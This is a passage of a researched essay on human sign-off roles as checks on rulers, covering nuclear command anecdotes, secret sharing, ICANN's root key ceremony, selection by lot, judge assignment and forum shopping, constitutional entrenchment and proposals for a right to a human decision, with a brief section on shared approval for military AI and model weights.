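The Pentagon's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, is less specific. In this account, Schlesinger recalls telling officers to send him any White House order that had not come through him, and not to act on it, but he does not mention nuclear weapons. He was also the source of the original press reports, which appeared two weeks after Nixon resigned. The reports angered the new president, Gerald Ford.

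History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that no document supports the story and that senior officers contradicted it. Taylor writes that General George Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later confirmed the story, but the words quoted from Brown describe only the normal routing of orders. Schlesinger probably did say something to Brown. No one knows whether it would have stopped a nuclear order, because Nixon never gave one.

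The instruction would in any case have had little legal force. Knight-Boyle makes the same point about General Mark Milley's instruction to officers to call him if they received a nuclear order in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that Newsweek found nothing to corroborate a similar story from April 2026, when a retired CIA analyst claimed that a general had stopped Trump from getting the nuclear codes.

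### Vasili Arkhipov and submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and called for the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be on board and helped calm him down.

Witnesses disagree about how this happened. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, remembered the outburst happening under water. In his account, quoted in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and then decided to surface.

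The National Security Archive (2022) places the crisis after the submarine had surfaced that night. An American plane fired past it and blinded the men on the tower with searchlights. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to Peace News, the accounts may be compatible, with Savitsky calling for the torpedo twice. Arkhipov's only public account, from 1997, leaves out his own role.

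It is also unclear whether Arkhipov had a veto. National Geographic (2016) gives the usual account, in which the captain needed the consent of all three senior officers. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive also says two others had to confirm the order. But Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes a private agreement among the three men. If that account is right, Arkhipov changed the captain's mind by giving him information and never had to withhold consent.

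Either way, he was much better placed to object than a missile crew, because he was at least Savitsky's equal, stood near him and could see what the Americans were doing. Like the fellow teachers who quit in Milgram's experiments, he showed that people could choose not to go along.

### Proposals for a second approval

India formally gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to a group. In January 2003 its government announced that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorise their use. The announcement did not include the council's voting rules, and ministers whom the prime minister can replace may do little to restrain him or her. India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which leaves it more time to consult.

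Several American proposals would require a second approval only for a nuclear first strike. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, reintroduced in January 2025, would require Congress's consent. Another, from Representative Scott Peters, would have the defence secretary certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would add a certification of legality from the attorney general, but would drop both certifications during an enemy attack.

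Knight-Boyle doubts that such rules would work. If the second official were dead or out of reach, or disagreed with the president, the country could be unable to respond to an attack. Officials would also have to decide what counts as an attack. She thinks giving an unelected official a veto would probably be unconstitutional, and that someone the president appointed would be a poor check anyway.

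The worry about being unable to respond is strongest for retaliation. In a first strike, deadlock means that nothing is launched, so it is much less dangerous, although a president already at war might see it differently. The president's power to appoint and dismiss the defence secretary is a harder problem. Ford dismissed Schlesinger in 1975, and a president who expected a refusal could do the same to any defence secretary. Congress would be more independent, but Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that few members have backed such bills and that they are unlikely to advance.

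### Splitting a secret with mathematics

People can ignore a rule that requires several approvals unless a lock enforces it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number among several people so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

The simplest version uses a straight line, because it takes two points to determine one. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

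- The first person gets f(1) = 10.
- The second gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2.
- The third gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The first two people can subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first share gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third people get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third people are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the secret is again 7.

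From their own share, the first person knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, and 6 if the secret were 4. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since every slope was equally likely, the share doesn't help them work out the secret.

Real systems use very large numbers so that nobody can guess the secret. To require k people instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine (a polynomial of degree k − 1). Combining the shares reveals the secret whether the people holding them are willing or coerced. Whoever creates the shares sees the secret, and so does anyone present when people reassemble it, unless the system uses a more elaborate method that never assembles it.

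### The internet's root key

A public system of this kind has protected the internet's address directory since 2010. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching numerical address in this directory. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the entries, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps that key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California.

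About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key, in a ceremony that ICANN streams online. Each site has seven volunteers, each of whom holds a physical key to a deposit box containing a smartcard. The original design requires at least three of the seven cards to activate the device. Seven other people hold parts of a backup, and five of them must cooperate to restore it.

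The system has kept working through disruptions, but partly by relaxing its own rules. In February 2020 the ceremony was delayed by several days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill into it. That April, during the pandemic, volunteers who could not travel sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff made enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but for one day ICANN held keys that the system was designed to keep from it.

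The root key is also an easy case. The participants know the date months ahead, nearly everyone wants the ceremony to succeed, and ICANN chooses volunteers who have little reason to refuse. It shows that people can run such a system for years, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government made a request that half the keyholders opposed.

### Orders to AI systems

Forethought proposes shared approval for autonomous weapons, one of several rules that might make it harder to use them against domestic opponents. Other rules would limit how much autonomous force one person can command or confine the weapons to a set area. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to seize power.

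Anyone who copies a powerful AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to require two people to authorise access to its weights.

These rules can easily have the same weakness as those for missile crews. A rule that two operators must confirm each drone strike would catch a rogue operator, as the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is meant to catch a mistaken one, but neither helps if the order comes from the head of state. To check a head of state, a rule has to cover that person's own orders and changes to the system's software. Forethought accepts that some of its rules might slow the adoption of AI, and it worries about falling behind foreign rivals.

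### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose each of seven keyholders independently has a 20% chance of approving an abusive request and a 90% chance of being available and willing to approve a proper one.

| Approvals needed, out of seven | Abusive request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 15% |
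| 7 | under 0.1% | 52% |

A threshold of four or five looks best here, but the choice depends on how bad each failure would be. Keyholders can repeat a failed ceremony the following week, but an order to shoot down an incoming missile can't wait. Keyholders also die, lose their keys or fall out with one another, and if three of the seven shares in a five-of-seven scheme disappear, nobody can recover the secret.

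A government that fears being unable to act can remove the requirement altogether. In the 1950s President Eisenhower worried that nobody would be able to reach him during a Soviet attack, and gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle reports that until 1968 standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers all recommended changing those orders.

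A high threshold also gives little protection if one person appoints all the keyholders. If a ruler picks seven loyalists, each with a 90% chance of approving an abusive request, the request passes a five-of-seven rule 97% of the time. Raising the threshold to six only lowers that to 85%. But if independent bodies choose three of the seven, each with the original 20% chance of approving, the request passes the five-of-seven rule 35% of the time.

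## Evidence on choosing sign-off holders by lot or by appointment

Selection by lot, also called sortition, fills a role by random draw from a large pool, as American courts do with jurors. It prevents a ruler from appointing seven loyal keyholders. Before the draw, the ruler doesn't know whom to groom, frighten or promise a career to, and afterwards there may be little time to do it.

### Bagg's case for the lot

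The political scientist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (Bagg, 2022) that choosing officials by lot removes three advantages that powerful people otherwise have. They can influence who gets a post, and they can reward or punish the holder's career, for instance with a well-paid job later. They also benefit from the blind spots that officials from the same political class tend to share.

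Bagg would use selection by lot only for narrow tasks. Legislators drawn by lot would need years of training, and whoever trained them or set their agenda would gain the influence that the lot was meant to remove. He instead proposes "citizen oversight juries", which would sit for a few days or weeks, hear advocates for both sides, and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a company in awarding a defence contract. Most sign-off roles are about this narrow, though a grand jury falls short of Bagg's design because it hears only the prosecutor.

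Narrowing the question that sign-off holders must answer deals with much of the worry about competence, but some roles, such as an anaesthesiologist's, require specialist training that most people drawn by lot from the electoral roll would lack.

Critics also object that voters can't remove a juror who decides badly. The columnist Sutherland (2026), in *The speed-camera approach to government*, treats this as a strength. He compares a jury to a kill switch, which people should be able to press without explaining why. This is a fair defence of a power to stop a single act, but it is weaker if the panel can also initiate action. *Constituency juries* (2025) reverses the objection by proposing that citizens drawn by lot should hold their elected representative to account, with power to impose sanctions.

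Bagg's answer on intimidation is less convincing when the threats come from a ruler, because his main concern is wealthy private interests. He accepts that people could still bribe or threaten jurors after the draw, but thinks these crude methods are easier to police than career favours. The police may work for the ruler, however, and the models of bribery and threats apply to drawn members as much as to appointed ones. Short service and secret votes help, but a federal grand jury can sit for 18 months, long enough for someone to find out who is on it.

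### What the draw does to the odds

Suppose 30% of a pool would approve anything the ruler asked and the rest would refuse an abusive request. A panel of 23 drawn at random from that pool would have about seven loyalists on average, too few to supply the 12 votes needed to approve such a request.

| How the 23 members are chosen | Chance that at least 12 approve |
|---|---|
| By lot, 30% of the pool loyal | 2% |
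| By lot, 50% loyal | 50% |
| By lot, 60% loyal | 84% |
| By the ruler, who misjudges one in five | 99.9% |

Choosing the panel by lot gives excellent protection against a ruler with a loyal minority, but very little against one whom most people would follow. A ruler who appoints the panel does equally well in either case, because 23 supporters aren't hard to find even in a country where most people are hostile.

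The 2% figure is based on the other 70% all refusing. If each of them has a one-in-five chance of being persuaded, a member's overall chance of approving is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%, and the panel approves 28% of the time.

The effect of choosing by lot also depends on who is in the pool. If 30,000 people in a pool of 100,000 are loyal, an official who strikes 40,000 of the other 70,000 from the list raises the chance of approval from 2% to 50%, even if every draw is fair. Striking 50,000 raises it to 84%.

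### Who gets into the pool

In Athens in the fourth century BC, officials used an allotment machine to assign jurors to courts on the morning of a trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. Jurors were drawn from male citizens over 30. Venice chose its doge, the head of state, through five draws by lot alternating with five votes, which made it very hard for any family to win the office by planning ahead. But the first draw was from the nobles of the Great Council. Bagg points out that lots from small pools like this could still stop one faction from taking over. These lots protected members of the elite from each other but did much less for everyone outside the pool.

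Officials in nineteenth-century Ireland packed juries at each stage of selection. Before the trial of the nationalist leader Daniel O'Connell in 1844, dozens of names went missing from Dublin's jury list, and the Crown's lawyers then struck every Catholic from the shortlist. The House of Lords later overturned his conviction, and Lord Denman, one of the judges, warned that such practices would make jury trial "a delusion, a mockery, and a snare". An act of 1871 took away the sheriffs' freedom to choose the names. Prosecutors could still set aside any number of jurors by telling them to "stand by", and Peter O'Brien did this so often that people called him Peter the Packer.

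In the American South, officials sometimes cheated in the draw itself. Fulton County, Georgia, put white jurors' names on white tickets and Black jurors' names on yellow ones. A judge then drew about 60 names for the panel in one Black defendant's case, and none belonged to a Black person. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in Avery v. Georgia (1953).

Federal courts were often selective too. Until the 1960s, many asked prominent citizens, known as "key men", to suggest suitable jurors. The Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968 replaced this with juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". Courts draw names mainly from voter lists and must add other sources where those lists leave too many people out. The recent Washington grand juries that refused to indict came from pools of this kind. Jurors chosen through key men might have been more willing to indict.

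The act still leaves some ways to shape the pool. For example, it disqualifies people who face a felony charge, so a government that charged many of its opponents would also remove them from future juries.

### Polling staff drawn by lot

Some countries choose the people who count votes by lot. Spanish town councils draw the three members of each polling station's board from its voters, and anyone who refuses without a good reason risks a fine or up to a year in prison. In Mexico, the electoral institute invites a random 13% of voters, trains those who agree and then makes a second selection, using a randomly drawn letter of the alphabet. More than 1.5 million people staffed the polls there in 2024. They count the ballots and sign the tally, so a party that wanted to falsify the totals would have to corrupt strangers in thousands of places.

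On election morning, Mexican officials replace missing staff with voters from the queue, so a party could get around the safeguard by sending its supporters early.

Amateurs also make mistakes. Cristian Challú, Enrique Seira and Alberto Simpser found in *The Quality of Vote Tallies* (2020) that over 40% of Mexican polling-station tallies contained inconsistencies. The errors did not seem to favour any party, and they were more common where staff had less education or more work. Random errors are much less dangerous than biased ones, but these errors still led to recounts, which reduced trust in elections. Nobody has compared these tallies with what party appointees would have produced in the same polling stations.

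### Auditors in Italy and India

The best causal evidence comes from audits of Italian towns. Professional auditors must review and approve each town's financial statements. Mayors could choose these auditors until Italy introduced a random draw in August 2011, during the European debt crisis. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors could not change the date. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compared towns that had switched with similar towns that had not yet switched.

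The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Net budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Towns did this without cutting spending. They collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing evaders whom it had suited mayors to ignore. The effects were larger where the old auditors were more likely to have been captured, for instance in towns with more corruption investigations.

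These auditors were accountants, and larger towns could only receive experienced ones. Vannutelli also found that the benefits grew with the auditor's expertise, so a draw from the general public might have achieved much less. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the same conclusion. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, and 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants and assigned auditors at random to half of them. False reports of compliance fell by 80% at those plants, which also polluted less. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't come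 from finding better people. But the experimenters also paid the auditors from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later tied their pay to accuracy, so they could not tell how much the random assignment achieved by itself.

Together with the Pakistani study of judicial appointments, this is decent evidence that people approve less when the person seeking approval did not choose them. It does not show that a panel drawn by lot would refuse a head of state, because no auditor in Italy or Gujarat was risking prison, and there seems to be no causal study of lots in a political sign-off role. Bagg says many questions remain about when his juries would work.

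### Assigning cases to judges

Many courts also assign cases to judges by lot, so that neither side can choose its judge. Someone has to run the draw, and in Poland the justice ministry has done so by computer since 2018. It refused to publish the algorithm until it lost a court case in 2021. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015), Adam Chilton and Marin Levy found signs that some American appeals courts did not form their panels randomly. Judges' schedules might explain part of this, and it does not necessarily mean that anyone tried to influence results.

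The parties can also manipulate the draw. In 2022, lawyers challenging Alabama's ban on gender-affirming care for minors dropped their lawsuits after the cases went to a judge they didn't want. Others soon filed a new lawsuit. A three-judge panel later found that 11 lawyers had engaged in judge-shopping.

A more reliable way to get a particular judge is to file where there are very few judges. In some divisions of the federal court in northern Texas, a single judge has received nearly every civil case. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended that cases that could affect an entire state or the country be assigned at random among all of a district's judges. The Northern District of Texas decided not to change its system.

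### Choosing the district

Choosing a district works like striking names from the list. In the arithmetic above, moving a case from a district where 30% of the pool is loyal to one where 60% is loyal would raise the chance of approval from 2% to 84%. Prosecutors can seldom choose the district for an indictment, but they have more freedom with demands for documents, where the choice can determine which judges hear objections.

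The Justice Department used this freedom in 2026. It had subpoenaed more than 20 clinics and hospitals for information about minors who received gender-affirming care. Every court that ruled on a challenge before 30 April had cancelled or narrowed the demand. On that day, the department asked a court in Fort Worth, Texas, to enforce its subpoena to Rhode Island Hospital, about 1,500 miles away. Law Dork's *The fight over DOJ's invasive trans care subpoenas* reports that the case went to Reed O'Connor, one of two active judges in that division, who granted the request within hours without hearing from the hospital.

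A week later, prosecutors in the same Texas district sent grand jury subpoenas to hospitals in New York and to Stanford's children's hospital in California. They asked NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, for the names and detailed records of every patient treated while a minor since January 2020. Patients found out only because NYU interpreted a state law as requiring it to tell them.

Judges elsewhere objected. Mary McElroy, a federal judge in Rhode Island, cancelled the hospital's subpoena on 13 May. She found in her order, *In Re* (McElroy, 2026), that the department had misled both her court and the one in Texas. She also quoted a 2024 speech in which O'Connor had called the department a "frequent forum shopper", meaning someone who looks for a friendly court. In *Coe v. Blanche* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan blocked the New York demands and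 described them as coming from "a hand-picked faraway jurisdiction". Just Security reports that the California judge who blocked the demand to Stanford's hospital also said records of care given in California had no apparent relevance to any crime that could be charged in northern Texas.

The department argues that challenges belong in the court supervising the grand jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Urges California Court to Stay Out of Transgender Health Case* (2026). That rule is sensible in ordinary cases, because otherwise subpoena recipients could themselves shop for a friendly judge. O'Connor found that prosecutors were running the investigation from northern Texas and that several potential targets were there, though he relied partly on evidence that the hospital could not see.

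Higher courts have not settled the matter. In August an appeals panel left Failla's order in place during the government's appeal (Heyward, *NYC families get reprieve in fight over trans youths' medical records*, 2026). Two of the three judges were Trump appointees, and no judge noted a dissent (Geidner, 2026). But twelve days earlier another appeals court had sided with the government over a different provider's subpoena. A majority held that wanting to end gender-affirming care is not an improper purpose and cannot justify cancelling a subpoena (WPLG, *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care*, 2026).

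A third appeals court heard the Rhode Island case on 7 October. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States* reports that the judges struggled with what would happen if they and the appeals court covering Texas ruled opposite ways. A government that can choose which court to start in may at least get a conflict between courts, and a hospital tired of paying lawyers might give in before anyone resolves it.

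### Long terms and several appointers

Appointment can have some of the advantages of selection by lot if the term is long and non-renewable, because the holder then has less reason to please whoever appointed them. Vannutelli found suggestive evidence for this in Italy, where switching to random selection of auditors brought larger benefits in towns whose outgoing auditor was in a first term and could hope for a second. A ban on reappointment might therefore have produced part of the benefit without random selection.

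Staggered terms delay a ruler from appointing a majority of members. If nine members each serve nine years and one leaves every year, it takes five years. This works only if the ruler can't dismiss members early or harass them into resigning.

Splitting appointments between several bodies also helps, if those bodies are really independent of one another. Italy's Constitutional Court has 15 judges, who each serve a single nine-year term. The president, parliament and the senior judiciary choose five each. Parliament needs a three-fifths majority to choose a judge, which makes it harder for one party to capture its seats but also makes them more likely to stay empty. One that fell vacant in November 2023 stayed empty for 15 months.

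Even a minority of loyal appointees can greatly increase a ruler's chance of getting approval. If a ruler appoints eight of the 23 members and the other 15 are drawn by lot from the pool that is 30% loyal, the ruler needs only four more votes. The chance of approval is then 70%, compared with 2% when all 23 are drawn by lot.

For roles that need expertise, drawing names by lot from a list of qualified people, as in Italy, avoids selecting either amateurs or handpicked loyalists, but it gives control of the pool to whoever decides who is qualified.

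## Constitutional evidence on protecting a human decision from repeal

Filling a role by lot achieves little if a bare majority in parliament can abolish the role. A constitution can make repeal harder, and the history of the grand jury suggests that this protection matters. England, where grand juries began, abolished almost all of them in 1933 with an ordinary act of Parliament. American federal prosecutors still need a grand jury because the Fifth Amendment requires one. In Hurtado v. California (1884), the Supreme Court held that the requirement doesn't bind the states, and about half of them now let prosecutors charge most felonies without a grand jury.

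England had less reason to keep its grand juries, because magistrates already screened the charges. The American states are a fairer comparison with the federal government because they shared its legal traditions, yet many of them dropped the grand jury requirement.

A constitution can entrench a role and still leave some of its details open to change. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury, but in Williams v. Florida (1970) the Supreme Court let a state use six jurors instead of twelve. If each juror independently has a 95% chance of voting to convict, the smaller jury raises the chance of a unanimous conviction from 54% to 74%.

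### How entrenchment works

Constitutions most often protect a provision from repeal by requiring a supermajority to amend it. An amendment to the US Constitution needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and then approval by three-quarters of the states, so any 13 states can block it. Other countries add a delay. In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election in between.

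A supermajority rule also has to cover its own repeal. Suppose abolishing juries takes two-thirds of parliament, but a simple majority can repeal the two-thirds rule. A government with 51% of the seats can then repeal the rule and go on to abolish juries. Something similar happened in Britain, where a 2011 act required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government sought an early election three times and fell short of two-thirds each time. It then introduced a short bill to set an election date, and the bill needed only a simple majority.

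Some constitutions put a few principles beyond amendment. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't mention juries or human decisions, though a court might conclude that letting software alone send someone to prison violates human dignity.

Courts have sometimes claimed the power to strike down amendments even without such a clause. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but not destroy its "basic structure". Within days, the government made one of the dissenters chief justice, passing over three senior judges who had ruled against it.

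Treaties bring in enforcers from outside the country, such as the EU court that saved Poland's Supreme Court judges from early retirement. Most treaties let a government leave by giving notice, so they work best when the country would lose a lot by leaving.

### South Africa's voting-rights crisis

When South Africa became a single country in 1910, men of any race could vote in the Cape if they met a literacy requirement and a property or income requirement. Under the country's founding act, Parliament could remove voters from the Cape's common roll because of their race only if two-thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together, agreed. A second section protected this rule from ordinary amendment, according to a summary of *Minister of the Interior v Harris*. Parliament removed Black voters from the common roll in 1936, when enough white politicians agreed to reach the two-thirds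 majority.

The National Party came to power in 1948 with a small majority. It wanted to move voters classified as Coloured, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry, to a separate roll that would elect a few white representatives. In 1951 it used simple majorities in each house to pass a law doing this. Its lawyers argued that Britain had given up control over South African legislation in 1931, so an old British statute could no longer bind Parliament to a particular voting procedure.

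On 20 March 1952, in *Harris and Others v. Minister of the Interior and Another*, the country's highest court unanimously rejected that argument and declared the law invalid. The government responded with an act that turned Parliament into a "High Court" that could overrule the judges by a simple majority. This body met in August without the opposition and reversed the judgment.

The judges struck down that act too, on 13 November, because they saw the new court as Parliament under another name. McWhinney's *Court Versus Legislature in the Union of South Africa* examines their five separate opinions. In each, the judge assumed that courts could strike down a voting law passed by the wrong procedure.

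Coloured voters therefore stayed on the common roll for the 1953 general election. The National Party increased its majority, but Prime Minister D. F. Malan still could not get a two-thirds vote in the joint sittings of 1953 and 1954.

In 1955 his successor, J. G. Strijdom, had Parliament increase the number of appeal judges who would hear challenges to its acts from five to eleven. Parliament also enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and gave the largest party in each province all of that province's elected seats. This raised the two-thirds majority of the two houses combined from 138 of 207 members to 166 of 248, but it also gave the National Party 77 senators. With the 94 lower-house seats it had won in 1953, the party had 171 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority.

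In 1956 a joint sitting removed the Coloured voters by the required majority, and the enlarged court upheld the change by ten votes to one. The legal scholar John Dugard called the manoeuvre "ingenious and devious", according to a South African truth commission document published by the history archive SAHA. Coloured South Africans lost even their separate representatives just over a decade later.

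The entrenched clause delayed the government by about five years and preserved people's votes through one election. It failed because a simple majority could still change the membership of the Senate and the court. Germany partly fixed this weakness in December 2024 by writing its constitutional court's 16 seats and single 12-year terms into the Basic Law, but it left the two-thirds majority needed to elect a judge in an ordinary statute.

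South Africa's 1956 act left in place another entrenched guarantee, the equal status of English and Afrikaans. Speakers of each language had votes and political parties to defend it.

### How long constitutions last

An entrenched clause can be lost when the constitution containing it is replaced. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. If the risk of replacement were constant, it would be about 3.6% a year, and a new constitution would have a 16% chance of lasting 50 years.

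The risk that a constitution will end early varies. *Well constituted constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) reports average lifespans of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, and quotes Ginsburg on "infant mortality". An early paper on the project, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), identifies ambitious executives as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. These are also the conditions in which a ruler is most likely to want a sign-off role removed.

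Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed, if many groups helped to write them and if they are fairly easy to amend. The last finding is a problem for anyone who wants to entrench a role, because a government that cannot amend a constitution may replace it.

These figures don't measure how long a particular safeguard lasts. A new constitution often copies clauses from the old one, and a government can ignore a clause for decades without repealing it.

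### Rights with organisations behind them

Whether governments obey a constitutional right seems to depend partly on who can defend it. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) examined six political rights using data on 186 countries. Governments respected the rights to form unions and political parties better where the constitution included them. The study found no such link for rights that people mostly exercise as individuals.

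*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, a later summary of their work, adds freedom of religion to the rights that seem to help. Free speech and the ban on torture are among those that don't. They argue that a right matters only if a government faces consequences for violating it. A union or church has members, money and a reason to fight, whereas a torture victim may have none of these.

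As with strong courts, the link may not be causal, because a country with powerful unions may write union rights into its constitution but might have respected them without that protection. *Empirical constitutional studies*, a review of the pair's book, finds their results credible but lists isolating cause and effect as one of the difficulties of this kind of research.

If the theory is right, juries are in a weak position on their own. Jurors serve for one case or a few months and have no association to defend their powers. In England, barristers defended those powers for them. Lawmakers could deliberately give lawyers this role by granting a bar association the right to sue whenever a government bypasses a jury.

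Doctors and engineers already have professional bodies, but these protect a role only if their members want to keep it. The American Psychological Association spent years helping to keep its members in military interrogations. A ruler can also take over a professional body or create a rival one.

Unions have the most direct interest in keeping people in their jobs. Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that an American nurses' union campaigned for patients to insist on a registered nurse rather than rely on technology. Self-interest makes unions dependable defenders of these jobs, though they would defend a useless role just as hard. Their leverage would shrink as machines took over their members' work, except in roles that the law still reserved for people.

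### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four reasons for giving people a right to have a human decide their case:

- People might make fewer mistakes than machines.
- The person affected might need a chance to take part and hear reasons.
- A decision by software might not be properly reasoned or fitted to the individual.
- Human decisions might have wider benefits for society.

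He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate, and human officials often give poor reasons or none. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets proper performance standards.

The fourth reason matters most for political power. Huq accepts that human involvement slows the state down and might, for example, limit the use of lethal drones. He also accepts that organisations with large amounts of data and computing power may gain too much control over everyone else. But he doubts that scattered individuals could use a legal right to correct this. Criminal suspects have had strong procedural rights for half a century, and the state has repeatedly found other ways to pressure them.

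This objection is persuasive against a right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, which someone has to claim after a machine has decided. It is weaker against a grand jury, which can refuse to indict even if the suspect never asks it to. Huq himself calls human decisions a useful, though not essential, tool of institutional design. He also thinks the constitutional right to a jury would stop a machine from replacing the jurors, just as it stops a judge from doing so.

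Part of his case relied on technical limits. He wrote in 2020 that machines could not make ethical judgments and would not in the foreseeable future, so many court decisions would stay with people anyway. AI systems can now produce a reasoned ethical argument about a case within seconds, so anyone who wants to keep those decisions human can no longer rely on machines being incapable.

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that American agencies could automate most of their decisions under existing law. An agency that fines a company for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but it doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works. The agency could similarly defend an algorithm by describing the algorithm's purpose and showing that it does at least as well as the officials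 it replaces. When courts decide how much procedure someone is owed, they weigh the person's interests, the risk of error and the government's costs, and the last two favor a cheap, accurate algorithm.

Human officials can decide poorly. Coglianese cites a study of 15 judges in one Social Security office, where some granted fewer than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%. He is probably right that software could make decisions like these more fairly.

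Coglianese also expects automation to prevent the "slippage and shirking" that occur when thousands of officials carry out a policy. But a ruler would also see an official's refusal of an unlawful order as shirking. Coglianese assumes that the systems' designers answer to the public, while sign-off roles matter most when the designers don't. He proposes a right to human empathy, which would guarantee that somebody listens, though that person might have nothing to refuse.

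Other scholars want people to keep the decision itself. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They think decisions about human beings involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms handle badly. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a federal law requiring an identifiable person to review every life-altering AI decision and record the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Being identifiable makes a reviewer easier to hold responsible but also easier to threaten.

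Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, takes a harsher view of Article 22, concluding that the right has "failed on all counts". He argues that keeping a person in the process is no longer enough and that the law should protect human agency in other ways.

New restrictions on government AI may be hard to pass. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, expects courts to settle most disputes over it under existing law, because there will be as many stories of algorithms that worked as of algorithms that ruined someone's life.

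### Proposed constitutional amendments

The most direct proposal came from the Swiss canton of Zurich, where the Pirate Party collected enough signatures for an initiative that included a constitutional right "not to be judged by a machine", according to the German text published by the cantonal parliament, the Kantonsrat Zürich. In May 2025 the parliament's members voted 170 to 5 against the initiative and 100 to 75 for a milder alternative, which they offered to voters. *Bericht aus dem Kantonsrat* (2025), a report by the party Die Mitte, says that the initiative's rights were so absolute that they left no room for competing interests. Its examples concern other parts of the initiative, such as a right to be forgotten that could stop archives from keeping records of state actions.

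Broader wording has been much easier to pass. Voters in Neuchâtel, another canton, approved a right to "digital integrity" with 91.5% of the vote in November 2024, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity*. The right covers the misuse of data and a right to a life offline, but has no clause on decisions by machines.

Greece may follow the same pattern. In May 2026 its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, proposed an amendment under which AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", as quoted by Newsday. Nobody could use that wording to demand a human judge. The newspaper To Vima warned that the promise to put AI in the constitution risked being "a nod to progress rather than a legal commitment".

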